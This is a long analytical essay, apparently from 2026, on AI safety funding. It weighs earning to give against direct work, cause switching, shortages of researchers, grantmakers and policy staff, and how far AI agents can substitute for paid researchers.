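Another solution is a donor lottery. If 50 people put in $20,000 each, one of them wins the right to decide where the $1 million goes. Everyone has a 2% chance of winning, so the expected amount each person directs is still $20,000. But only the winner has to do research, and with $1 million to give away, the research is worth doing properly. Todd said he would probably enter one.

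In 2026 there is also a shortage of grantmakers. In 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, says he expects a new AI grantmaker there to direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, he says, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. It would take 240 of the engineers above to donate $30 million in a year.

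This comparison overstates the grantmaker's value, because most of the money would still be spent later without them. If a year's delay destroys 20% of the money's value, hiring the grantmaker saves $6 million, as much as 48 engineers give. Someone who could get such a job should probably still take it while money is plentiful, but few people can. 80,000 Hours describes even entry-level grantmaking jobs as hard to get. After a large fall in funding, grantmakers would have less unspent money to direct, so donors would become more valuable relative to them.

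### Fading commitment

People who take a well-paid job to donate may gradually stop donating. Their colleagues spend freely, their own expenses grow, and nobody at work minds if they give nothing. A direct worker who loses interest in the mission may still do useful work until they leave, but a donor who stops giving no longer contributes.

The risk that a donor will stop giving can greatly reduce their expected lifetime donations. Someone who gives $125,000 a year for ten years donates $1.25 million. If there is a 5% chance each year that they stop for good, the expected total falls to about $1 million. At 20% a year, it falls to about $560,000. Comparisons with the break-even figure should use expected donations after allowing for this risk.

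When 80,000 Hours began, it was very worried that people who planned to earn to give would not keep donating, but it says it has since seen many people keep to their plans. It recommends making a public pledge, spending time with other donors, and choosing a workplace where giving does not seem strange. Many of its readers work in what it calls fairly "nerdy" places, which it thinks are more accepting of earning to give than banking or fashion. Its impression is useful but probably too favourable, because people who stop donating have little reason to stay in touch with a careers charity. The low donations in the 2020 survey are a reason to take the worry seriously, although many of those respondents had never given much.

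### Harmful jobs

Some well-paid jobs do harm, and a person who wants to donate has a motive to overlook that harm. One participant in the 2025 debate was reluctant to encourage earning to give because people can use their donations to justify taking jobs in finance, oil or AI capabilities that the participant considered unethical.

80,000 Hours agrees that people should not take harmful jobs in order to donate, even if the donations seem to outweigh the harm, and thinks anyone who considers themselves an exception is almost certainly wrong. Its main example of the danger is FTX. It cites medicine as a well-paid field that is useful in itself. This reply works for most professions, but people disagree about which jobs are harmful, and finance is on both the critic's list of unethical industries and 80,000 Hours' list of well-paid ones.

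Very high earners face an additional temptation to act badly to protect their fortunes. 80,000 Hours does not think this is a big concern for accountants or doctors who donate. For people trying to become extremely rich, it recommends advisers who will challenge them, proper corporate governance and a plan to hand decisions about the money to others. It also notes that politicians and heads of large organisations face similar temptations, so avoiding all such careers would leave power to people who worry less about misusing it.

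#### Jobs at AI companies

An engineer who helps an AI company build more capable models and donates to AI safety may be paying to reduce a risk that their own work increases. These jobs pay well and suit many former safety researchers, so the problem is likely to come up often after a fall in funding.

The usual defence of working at top AI companies is that someone else would do the work anyway. A commenter on *Agrippa's Shortform*, a forum thread, argued that if effective altruists avoid these companies, less safety-conscious people will replace them. The commenter also credited safety-minded employees with setting up safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and expected them to help release advanced AI responsibly.

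This defence is much stronger for safety jobs than for earning to give. Someone on a safety team, or senior enough to influence a release, can act on their concern about AI risk through their job. Someone who takes the best-paid engineering job may spend all day making models more capable, and their views might not affect the result. The company also presumably hired them because they seemed better than the next candidate, so a replacement would probably have advanced capabilities somewhat less.

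The fair comparison is with a harmless job that pays less. Let E be the extra amount the person could donate by choosing the AI company, and H the safety spending needed to cancel out the risk that a year of their work adds. If a replacement would have added a share r of that risk anyway, the AI company job comes out ahead only if:

E > (1 − r) × H

For example, suppose the AI company job allows an extra $100,000 in donations and a replacement would have done 90% as much to raise the risk. The job is better only if cancelling out a year of the engineer's work would cost less than $1 million. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this cost, H, which could be close to zero for an accountant and very large for a leading researcher. Even if the job passed this test, 80,000 Hours would still object, because it opposes doing harm for the sake of donations even when the donations seem to outweigh the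 harm.

Donors from AI companies may also be less independent than they appear. Those who own shares could lose money from the regulation or delay that some safety groups campaign for. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has already grown too close to these companies. A safety group with 100 donors at the same AI company would be protected against a few of them losing interest, but it might hesitate to criticise their employer, and a fall in the company's share price could reduce all their donations at once.

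## The case for moving to other cause areas

AI safety workers who lose their funding can also use their skills on a different problem, perhaps one whose donors still have money. Whether they should move depends on how the problems compare and which jobs they could get.

### How people compare causes

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by looking for problems that were important, neglected and tractable. Importance, which many people call scale, is how much good it would do to solve the problem. A problem is tractable if extra effort makes real progress on it. Together with neglectedness, these give an estimate of what one more dollar achieves:

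good per extra dollar = S × T × N

- S is the good done by solving 1% of the problem.
- T is the percentage of the problem that a 1% rise in resources would solve.
- N is the percentage by which one dollar raises the resources.

Funding enters directly only through N. In a field that spends $100 million a year, another $1 million is a 1% rise. If a donor leaves and spending falls to $50 million, the same $1 million is a 2% rise, so each dollar does twice as much good, provided S and T stay the same. (The earlier two-input model gave a smaller increase because it also counted the workers who were still there.)

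A fall in funding can also lower tractability. If the donor who left paid for shared offices and training, the remaining researchers may get less done. But the scale of the problem does not change, because the harm that AI could do does not depend on how much money donors have.

### People who cannot get funding

This comparison assumes that a person could work on any of the problems, but some people can't. A researcher with no grant and no savings may achieve almost nothing in AI safety, however important the field is, while another cause has a salaried job open.

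Let v be the value of a year of funded AI safety work and w the value of a year of funded work in the other cause. The chance of finding funding is p in AI safety and q in the other cause. If an unfunded year achieves nothing, moving does more good when:

w/v > p/q

The case for moving is strong for someone who has run out of funders but weak for someone who has lost only one of several. If a person has a 20% chance of funding in AI safety and a 70% chance elsewhere, the other work needs to be only 29% as valuable as the AI safety work to match its expected value. If their chance in AI safety is 80%, the other work would have to be 14% more valuable.

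Competition for safety jobs also strengthens the case for moving, because a capable applicant who leaves is often easy to replace. But if the new cause is just as crowded, they will add little there either.

### Moral uncertainty and spreading effort

Some people doubt longtermism itself. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that it is right and a 40% chance that people alive today should come first. They could multiply each view's probability by what would be at stake if it were right. This tends to favor longtermism, because there could be so many future people. Or they could divide resources between the two views, so that neither gets everything.

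Open Philanthropy called its version of the second approach worldview diversification. A reader of Berger and Oehlsen's *Our planned allocation to GiveWell’s recommendations* (2023) asked whether the organization might drop it and use a single exchange rate between causes. Its leaders still disagreed about diversification in 2026. In Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), chief executive Alexander Berger counts it as a modest extra reason to support GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants, while a colleague thinks the funding bar already accounts for it.

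Diversification works better for a fund than for a person. A fund can give 30% of its money to a cause, but a researcher can't usefully spend 30% of each week on malaria. The case for a researcher to switch depends on whether the other cause has too few people and too little money overall. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* roughly estimated that 50% of the money it looked at went to global health, 30% to catastrophic risks and 10% to animal welfare. Someone who thinks animal welfare should get much more than 10% has a reason to work on it.

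The diversification argument for moving to other causes doesn't depend on a fall in AI safety funding. If a large donor leaves and AI safety's share of resources drops below what a diversifier wanted, they should want to put resources back in.

People can also support other causes without changing jobs. In the November 2022 forum thread *Where are you donating this year, and why?*, the user Ardenlk described working mostly on the long-run future while donating monthly to the Animal Welfare Fund. Ardenlk guessed, without much confidence, that the money did more good there.

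### The argument from neglectedness

One small donor made a similar split and explained the reasoning in detail. *My donation budget and fallback donation allocation*, written in October 2022, describes a budget of $1,000 a month, of which $12,000 was unspent. The donor was thinking of giving $5,000 to one of four funds run by EA Funds, and weakly preferred them in this order:

1. Animal Welfare Fund
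2. Long-Term Future Fund
3. EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism movement
4. Global Health and Development Fund, a long way behind

The donor thought the long-term future was probably the most important of these areas. But the Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund were already funding work on it, and they gave almost nothing to animal welfare. Without those two funders, the donor might well have ranked the Long-Term Future Fund first. The donor ranked global health last because GiveWell already raised tens of millions of dollars a year for it.

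Some evidence supported the view that animal welfare was neglected. *Historical EA funding data*, a tally of public grants, projected that effective animal charities would get about 5% of EA funding in 2022, the lowest share since 2015.

In November, after the Future Fund collapsed, the donor posted again to ask whether the ranking still made sense. The answer depended partly on how many of the Future Fund's projects would now seek funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. The donor also wondered whether to give immediately or wait until the situation was clearer.

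The collapse was, by the donor's own reasoning, a reason to move money towards AI safety, though not a conclusive one, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund was still giving. But the Long-Term Future Fund's need had clearly grown, since it raised its bar for grants that month and was appealing for donations by the following August.

The donor never applied the October ranking to time. Even when longtermist work seemed well funded, the donor thought AI safety and biosecurity were better subjects to read and talk about than animal welfare. Extra money does not make a problem less worth understanding, and it can create more jobs. As the two-input model showed, a shortage of money is a better reason to donate to a field than to join it.

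#### Why the most important problem usually stays the same

Differences in scale between problems can be much larger than changes in funding. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. If those guesses are anywhere near right, nuclear work would have to be about 100 times as neglected or tractable to match AI safety. Halving or doubling AI safety's budget hardly affects that comparison, but it could easily change the order of two causes that were nearly equal, as they were for the donor.

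Open Philanthropy also concluded, after reviewing its priorities in 2023, that the case for spending more on catastrophic risks had grown stronger, because better projects were available to it with the Future Fund gone. It aimed to roughly double this spending over the next few years if it could find enough projects above its new, higher bar. A researcher who left AI safety in early 2023 because of the lost funding would have left while the largest funder was planning to expand.

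### Whether other causes had money

Moving to another cause helps an unfunded worker only if that cause has the money to fund them. In 2022 and 2023, several of the obvious alternatives were also losing funding.

#### Biosecurity and nuclear risk

These moves are natural for a longtermist because the aim of the work stays the same. However, the Future Fund had also been a large funder of pandemic prevention, so its collapse left a funding gap there too.

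Nuclear policy had a separate problem, the loss of one of its main funders. According to its *Nuclear Challenges*, the MacArthur Foundation made its last grants to the field in 2022. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, expected this to leave a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, even with new funders such as Longview. An AI policy analyst who moved to nuclear policy that winter would have arrived just as MacArthur left.

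#### Global health and animal welfare

Moving to another cause area means working towards a different goal. Someone who worries about AI mainly for the sake of people alive today would see no loss in that, but a committed longtermist may think it gives up most of the value of their work.

Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give GiveWell's recommended charities $500 million in 2022. It gave $350 million because a fall in the stock market had reduced its assets, Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. It committed $100 million a year for 2023 to 2025. Its bar for global health rose from between 1,100 and 1,200 times its benchmark in July 2022 to slightly over 2,000 times. At the new bar it would pay about $50 for an extra year of healthy life, compared with roughly $87 before.

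GiveWell had been preparing to raise $1 billion a year by 2025. In *Open Philanthropy's 2023-2025 funding of $300 million*, it said its researchers had found more cost-effective projects than it expected to be able to fund. Global health was therefore short of money at the same time as AI safety.

Animal welfare grants do not appear to have been easier to get than longtermist ones. *The EA Animal Welfare Fund (Once Again) Has Significant Room For More Funding* (kierangreig, Dullaghan and colleagues, 2023) says the fund expected to have about $5 million that year, down from $7 million. From mid-2022 to mid-2023 it received about 350 applications and supported about 60, or 17%. The Long-Term Future Fund supported 30% over a similar period. If one person had those chances, their animal welfare project would have to be about 1.75 times as valuable as their longtermist project to justify switching.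 The two funds had different applicants, so this is only a rough guide.

A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* calculated from its figures that between 2022 and 2024 funding fell by 9% for global health, 13% for longtermist causes and 23% for animal welfare. The tally left out some growing funders, and after adding them its author withdrew the conclusion that total funding was falling. Even so, the figures are a reason not to assume that money leaving AI safety goes to other causes.

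Funding for these causes fell together because they shared donors, and those donors held similar assets. Moskovitz's fortune supported all of them except most nuclear work. One of the Animal Welfare Fund's managers guessed that 3–30% of its donations in any year came from cryptocurrency. In the discussion *What's a view you hold most EA-minded animal advocates would disagree with?*, a grantmaker said that animal groups that got most of their money from one funder were often too nervous to invest in long-term growth.

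A worker who wants to escape a fall in funding should therefore consider who pays for the new job as well as which problem it addresses. Global health has an advantage because the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and Bloomberg Philanthropies all fund it on a large scale, and none of them depends on Facebook shares or a crypto exchange. Government money is less safe than it looks, as the American aid cuts of 2025 showed.

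### Which skills transfer

Matthew Gentzel is one of two staff members whose biographies on Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page describe moves between causes. He was a policy researcher with OpenAI and led research for a US government commission on AI and national security, and he now investigates grants on nuclear weapons policy. He already knew part of the new subject because his earlier work covered how AI might affect nuclear strategy.

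Zach Freitas-Groff moved in the opposite direction. He was a research analyst on global poverty, took a doctorate in economics at Stanford and now investigates AI grants. Neither biography mentions a loss of funding as a reason for the move. They show that policy analysis and the ability to judge research can be useful in several causes, but a sample of two people who both ended up with good jobs is biased toward success.

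Technical skills transfer less evenly. The 2026 biosecurity call in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* included work that a machine learning engineer could start almost immediately:

- testing whether AI models can help experts create dangerous pathogens
- training classifiers to detect people misusing a model
- trying to get round the safeguards at AI companies

The same call asked for a cheap device to measure particles inside a respirator, and for ways to make air filters from household textiles. An engineer who has only trained language models would need a partner or a lot of retraining to work on either. An AI safety theorist could use their general research skills in malaria prevention, but almost none of their specialist knowledge.

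### The position in 2026

AI safety now has more money than ever, while some sources of funding for other longtermist work have closed. When EA Funds replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August, it narrowed the fund's scope to AI because it saw fewer opportunities in biosecurity and nuclear risk and had little expertise in those areas.

Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. Since August 2022, more than 2,000 donors have contributed to the fund, and it has granted over $3.5 million for work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Longview decided that running a public fund across several causes took too much attention from advising major donors, which it does better.

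The closures hurt small donors and unusual projects most. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements for the two funds it had relied on, and only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready for an evaluation in 2026.

The financial loss is small. The Emerging Challenges Fund gave away less than $1 million a year, while Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants have grown by more than $100 million a year since 2024. Nuclear work has also gained a little. Longview helped launch a $10 million Nuclear Consortium in 2025 and had four nuclear grantmakers going into 2026, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

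Funding looks much worse for work that is neither on AI nor among a large funder's biosecurity priorities. Another commenter on the 2025 funding update reported that ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, had to shrink massively, and that two other catastrophic-risk research groups had also shrunk. In its biosecurity call, Coefficient listed food resilience among the subjects it was much less likely to fund. Someone who moved from AI safety to food resilience after FTX's collapse may have had to look for funding twice.

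#### The billion dollars for GiveWell

Funding for global health has recovered. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, nearly doubling the total it had committed to them over the previous decade. GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025, and in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) it said it expected its grants to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026.

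Coefficient made the increase mainly because it expects Good Ventures and other donors to have much more to give in future. If they do, good projects will be harder to find later, so it makes sense to fund more of them now and help charities grow in time to use the extra money. At its new, lower bar for global health, Coefficient will pay about $100 for a year of healthy life. It described the increase as a one-off surge and warned that the expected money depends on extremely volatile assets and might never arrive.

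More money does not automatically mean more jobs for former AI safety researchers. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes a need for concrete plans and leaders who can carry them out. Coefficient Giving offers $200,000 to $10 million to develop an idea for a new fund, and $10 million to $50 million or more to start running one. Each fund needs a general manager responsible for solving a particular problem. An experienced research director might be a good candidate, but a recent graduate with six months of safety research would have to look for a more junior job at an expanding charity.

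Most of these causes were short of money at the same time in 2023, and AI safety, biosecurity and global health are all growing in 2026. Other causes are therefore least likely to have spare money when AI safety workers most need it.

### Whether advanced AI makes other causes pointless

Some people argue that advanced AI will arrive so soon that working on anything else is a waste of time. If they are right, even an unfunded safety researcher has no other cause worth moving to. The argument has an optimistic version, a pessimistic one and one based on uncertainty.

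Optimists expect superhuman AI that shares human aims to eradicate malaria and end factory farming. Defenders of other causes reply that lives saved over the next five years still count, even if AI solves the problem in the sixth. They add that inventing a solution is only part of the work. Effective HIV drugs already exist, but people die without them when governments stop paying for delivery. AI could also make factory farms cheaper to run, which would make campaigns for animal welfare laws more important. A sceptic of these arguments answered that cheap lab-grown meat might spread within a couple of years once AI had designed the process, because investors would pay for many production plants at once. That is possible, but only if people are willing to eat it and governments allow it.

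If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, work on other causes keeps about 90% of its expected value. Pessimists think nothing else will have mattered because they expect AI to kill everyone. Nuclear war could also wipe out most of what charities achieve, yet few people conclude that everyone should work on preventing it.

The third version of the argument is that AI will change the world so unpredictably that people should save their resources and wait. But experts leave a field that has stopped hiring. The same uncertainty applies to AI safety, where today's research may turn out to be about the wrong kind of system.

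How much value another cause loses depends largely on how soon its benefits arrive. The table shows how much of a benefit's expected value remains if there is a fixed chance each year that AI makes the work irrelevant.

| Benefit arrives after | 5% chance a year | 10% chance a year | 20% chance a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 90% | 81% | 64% |
| 10 years | 60% | 35% | 11% |
| 30 years | 21% | 4% | 0.1% |

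This only slightly weakens the case for handing out bednets, but it undermines the case for a campaign that needs 30 years to change a country's diet, unless the campaign also affects how AI turns out. Coefficient Giving applies similar reasoning to its own budget. It is spending the money sooner partly because it thinks advanced AI, if it goes well, could make the world so rich that global health needs far fewer donations.

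The replies do not answer a better argument for AI safety, which is that other causes may keep most of their value and still be much less important than AI. A commenter made this argument, and the defenders accepted that they had not tried to compare the causes overall. It is probably the strongest reason to stay in AI safety for someone choosing between two funded jobs. It is a much weaker reason for someone whom no safety funder will pay, because they cannot do the safety work anyway.

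Short timelines should also affect which move that person makes. If there is a 20% chance each year that AI overtakes the new work, two years of retraining would use up 36% of the time that work was expected to matter. A machine learning engineer who can start testing biosecurity safeguards next month avoids most of that loss. A master's degree in epidemiology would have to lead to much better work to make up for the delay.

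## Whether AI safety is short of money or of people

Earning to give looks better if AI safety mainly lacks money, and direct work if it mainly lacks people. In late 2026 the field has far more money than a year earlier, and employers still struggle to fill important posts. But thousands of applicants cannot get into the field, and some kinds of work still lack funds.

### Funding in 2025 and 2026

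The November edition of Manifund's digest compares each funder's AI safety giving in 2025 with what it may give in 2026. The funders include Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, and the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | a managing director's forecast |
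| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | a target on a hiring page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | the most it plans to give, across several causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100 million | its target for money raised |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | recommendations from a finished round |
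| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million | private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million | mostly Manifund's projections |

The columns add up to about $566 million and $1.85 billion, so funding would more than triple. Some of the money is counted twice, because Coefficient supports BlueDot, the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone's first round. These overlaps hardly affect the totals, because BlueDot, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund's successor are among the four smaller funders, and leaving them out would lower the 2026 total by only $23 million.

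The uncertain estimates matter much more. In June the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, was finalising more than $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience. By November it had not published a list of them, and the programme also covers subjects such as AI's effect on young people. Macroscopic's figure includes animal welfare, and Astralis may not spend everything it raises this year. Halving the figures for Macroscopic, Astralis, the OpenAI Foundation and Longview would still leave a total of about $1.5 billion.

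Coefficient's billion is also hard to check. By mid-October, its public lists showed about $287 million of AI-related grants for 2026, and it had announced at least another $240 million elsewhere, including $160 million for one organisation, Resolution. That makes roughly $527 million publicly announced with eleven weeks of the year left. Even if Coefficient gave nothing more and the four uncertain figures were all double the true amounts, the total would be nearly double that of 2025.

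Money has become more plentiful, but the number of good projects may have grown too, so some of them may still lack enough funding.

### Junior and senior researchers

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and they included AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. The interviewees complained most about a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise juniors. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people before quality suffers, so employers with money to spare hire only people who need little supervision. They judge this mostly from their own experience of working with the candidate, or from that of someone they trust.

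Teichman did all the interviews and analysis himself, and the write-up summarises impressions rather than giving counts. He spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research. MATS has an interest in the subject, since it trains researchers and ended the write-up by inviting donations. Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview all support MATS. But the finding that supervisors are in short supply is easier to believe coming from MATS, because such a shortage lowers the value of training more junior researchers.

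A few large organisations, by contrast, had enough supervisors for more staff, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring, so neither donations nor better applicants could have helped.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an April 2026 review of about three years of published material on hiring, shows how crowded the junior end of the field has become. It projects that research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, even though many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The whole field had an estimated 1,100 workers in 2025. There are probably fewer new people than fellows, because keen applicants often do several programmes in a row. The workforce estimate may also be too low, as a grantmaker at Coefficient has argued.

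Even with generous allowances, the supervisors will not go round. Suppose 1,500 different people finish a fellowship, 80% of them want to stay, and each supervisor can take on four. The field would need 300 supervisors with no one else to look after. It had only about 600 technical workers in 2025, and many of those were juniors themselves. (The 80% is what MATS reports for its own alumni. The review's author doubts that every programme does as well.)

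Many others could do similar work to a junior researcher who loses a grant, and a new donor might not be enough to create a job. When a research manager leaves, the field also loses places for several junior researchers.

### Operations staff and managers

Far fewer programmes train people for the rest of the work, such as running programmes, managing staff and starting organisations. In spring 2026, the organisers of a new residency for such generalists counted about seven generalist fellowships, with roughly 300 fellows a year.

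This imbalance is weaker evidence than it seems, because the training places are roughly in proportion to the jobs. The organisers estimate that a few hundred people do this kind of work and a few thousand do research. More tellingly, they report that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified candidates, while other vacancies often attract between zero and five, out of hundreds of applications. The organisers had a reason to stress this gap, since they were advertising their residency, but the review also found that operations posts, especially senior ones, are among the hardest to fill.

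Part of this shortage arises because employers want programme managers who already know AI safety well, whereas they can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field. Experienced managers rarely have that knowledge, and the junior people who have it usually lack management experience. The review's author thought almost no candidates outside the community had experience of building a field. When a reader questioned this, the author answered that such people exist but are very difficult to find. A later commenter still found the claim astounding and pointed to the environmental, labour and social justice movements, where tens of thousands of people do this kind of work.

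If the commenter is right, money could ease the problem, because an employer could pay an experienced organiser to spend six months learning about AI before expecting much from them. But if the work needs contacts and background knowledge that take years to build, a larger budget will do little in the short run.

The review found no solid evidence of a shortage or a surplus of founders. It draws heavily on what MATS and Coefficient's grantmakers have published, so it is not independent confirmation of the other findings. Its author acknowledged this reliance and having been in the field for four months.

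### Grantmakers

Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving thinks the worst shortage is of people who decide where the money goes. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), he wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years, but too few people could find and check projects for them. A former Coefficient grantmaker estimated, after about twenty minutes' thought, that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants. If they handle the whole $1.85 billion this year, each is responsible for an average of $31 million to $62 million.

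The best evidence for Muehlhauser's view comes from Coefficient's technical safety team, which roughly tripled its staff in a year and increased its grants from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. The team judged that each dollar did about as much good as before. If it had been running out of good projects, the later grants should have looked worse. However, the team was evaluating its own grants, and the field was growing at the same time, so there were more projects to choose from.

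#### Objections to the claim

The writer Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found the claim hard to reconcile with what he saw. He could name five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. The fund also hires part-time evaluators for a month or two, and they give away millions. He wondered why, if that works, Coefficient needs so many specialists.

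Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation can lack money for several reasons:

- It wants less of its income to come from Coefficient, and other money is harder to find.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient's bar.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting in a queue because nobody has time to look at it.

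Only the last two are shortages of grantmakers. An organisation below the funding bar is short of money, since a bigger budget would lower the bar. One that wants other supporters is short of independent donors, and a person earning to give could help it directly. Muehlhauser did not say how many organisations fall into each group, so his reply doesn't show how large the grantmaker shortage is.

Marcus Abramovitch, who also makes grants, tried to check the claim with rough arithmetic. He guessed that the field had 1,400 people and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten people, that is fewer than three organisations per grantmaker, and many grants are simple renewals. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the hardest part of the job is creating new organisations, which means spotting a gap, finding a founder and helping them begin. The count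 should therefore also include people who could work in the field if someone funded them.

Abramovitch was not convinced, because plenty of money and too few projects could equally mean that grantmakers should run projects themselves. This seems the better argument for anyone who could do either job well, but it is weaker for people who are good at judging plans and would make poor founders. Muehlhauser agreed that founders are scarce, but thought that more grantmakers would find more of them.

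The shortage also depends on how carefully funders want to investigate. Another commenter asked why Coefficient did not lower its standard of proof. If each investigation took half as long, the same staff could handle twice as many. The former Coefficient grantmaker, now at Astralis, thought funders were already investigating less thoroughly than a year earlier.

Muehlhauser's post was a job advertisement, and he had extended the application deadline because too few people had applied. By mid-October, according to Manifund, Coefficient's careers page listed no open roles and directed would-be founders to a new call for AI safety organisations, with grants from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Coefficient may have filled its posts, or it may have run out of managers to train new people, a limit Muehlhauser had mentioned. Someone who left a research job in May and spent the summer preparing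 to apply there would have found no vacancy.

### Political advocacy

Political advocacy is reportedly short of money even though research has plenty. The main reason is American tax law. Charities registered under section 501(c)(3) can receive tax-deductible gifts, but they may do only limited lobbying and cannot support candidates. Groups registered under section 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit, but their donors get no deduction. A private foundation such as Good Ventures cannot pay for political campaigns and is tightly restricted in funding lobbying. Much of the money from the field's largest source therefore can't go to this work.

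In 2026 a writer who was setting up an advisory service for AI safety donors said that research charities had plenty of money but lobbying groups were still very short of it. She gave no budgets or lists of unfunded projects, and her service would benefit if donors wanted advice on neglected work. Still, the legal restrictions make her account plausible, and it fits Todd's earlier estimate that groups Good Ventures avoids must meet a higher standard to get funding.

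Without the deduction, these gifts cost the donor more. The engineer in the earlier example gave $125,000 to registered charities at a cost of about $97,000 in take-home pay. Giving up the same take-home pay would provide only $97,000 for a lobbying group. To do as much good overall, each dollar to the group would have to do about 29% more good than a dollar to the charities, which is not very difficult when research charities are already well funded.

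A fall in charitable funding would also affect advocacy groups differently. Those funded from individuals' taxed income might lose little directly if a foundation closed. But they could lose money if their donors switched to supporting research charities that had lost funding, as some probably would.

More money might not be enough, because experienced political staff seem to be scarce too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites unpublished data pointing to this shortage, and adds that almost no current information on what policy organisations need is public. Many jobs also require living in Washington or Brussels, or holding a particular citizenship, which rules out many of the fellows available internationally.

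### Whether money can buy research

AI agents can now do some research work, so a field with money but too few people could pay for agents instead of hiring. In the earlier model, this would raise σ, the elasticity of substitution between money and workers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives some of the best evidence on how much research work AI agents can do. In October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the 46% does not mean that agents can do nearly half of all research. Agents still depended on people for longer tasks. Fortune (2026) described an earlier OpenAI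 report in which more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human help.

An agent that often fails can still save money. Take a three-hour task that costs $450 if a person does it at $150 an hour. Suppose an attempt by an agent costs $50 and checking the result takes half an hour, or $75. If the attempt fails, the person does the task after all. Trying the agent first pays off if:

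chance of success > (cost of attempt + cost of check) / cost of a person doing it

Here the chance of success has to exceed $125/$450, or 28%. The average task is well above that threshold, and serving code is just below it. But if only a senior researcher can do the check, and half an hour of their time is worth $300, the chance of success has to exceed 78%, and almost nothing except monitoring is worth handing to an agent. A junior researcher's work also needs checking, which narrows the difference between using a junior and using an agent. The shortage of supervisors therefore limits the amount of research that money can buy from agents, too.

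#### Checkable work and judgement

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found a similar divide. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured how long a skilled person would need for tasks that models complete half the time. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

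Models did worse where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's staff scored them. The staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Designing evaluations is a large part of AI safety work, so this result affects what a safety funder could buy. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

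A cheaper agent is not a full replacement for a person if it soon stops making progress. In July METR (2026) tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, for each 1% improvement. It then ran six agents on the problem, each with a budget above $10,000. The budget at which a person would have achieved as much as an agent was between zero and $3,000.

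At $150 an hour, $3,000 pays for 20 hours of a person's time. Agents could replace up to about 20 hours of human work on this problem, and beyond that, spending on people was more effective. METR compares research to picking apples, where agents quickly take all the fruit they can reach and running them again does not help them reach higher. In the model's terms, σ is high for the first few thousand dollars and low after that. METR's cost estimates are rough, and the best agents it tested were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Stronger models have come out since, so the limit is probably higher now.

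#### Spending per researcher

In mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. By the November report the median was $2,400 a day at list prices. The heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The August and November figures may be based on different prices, but usage has clearly grown quickly.

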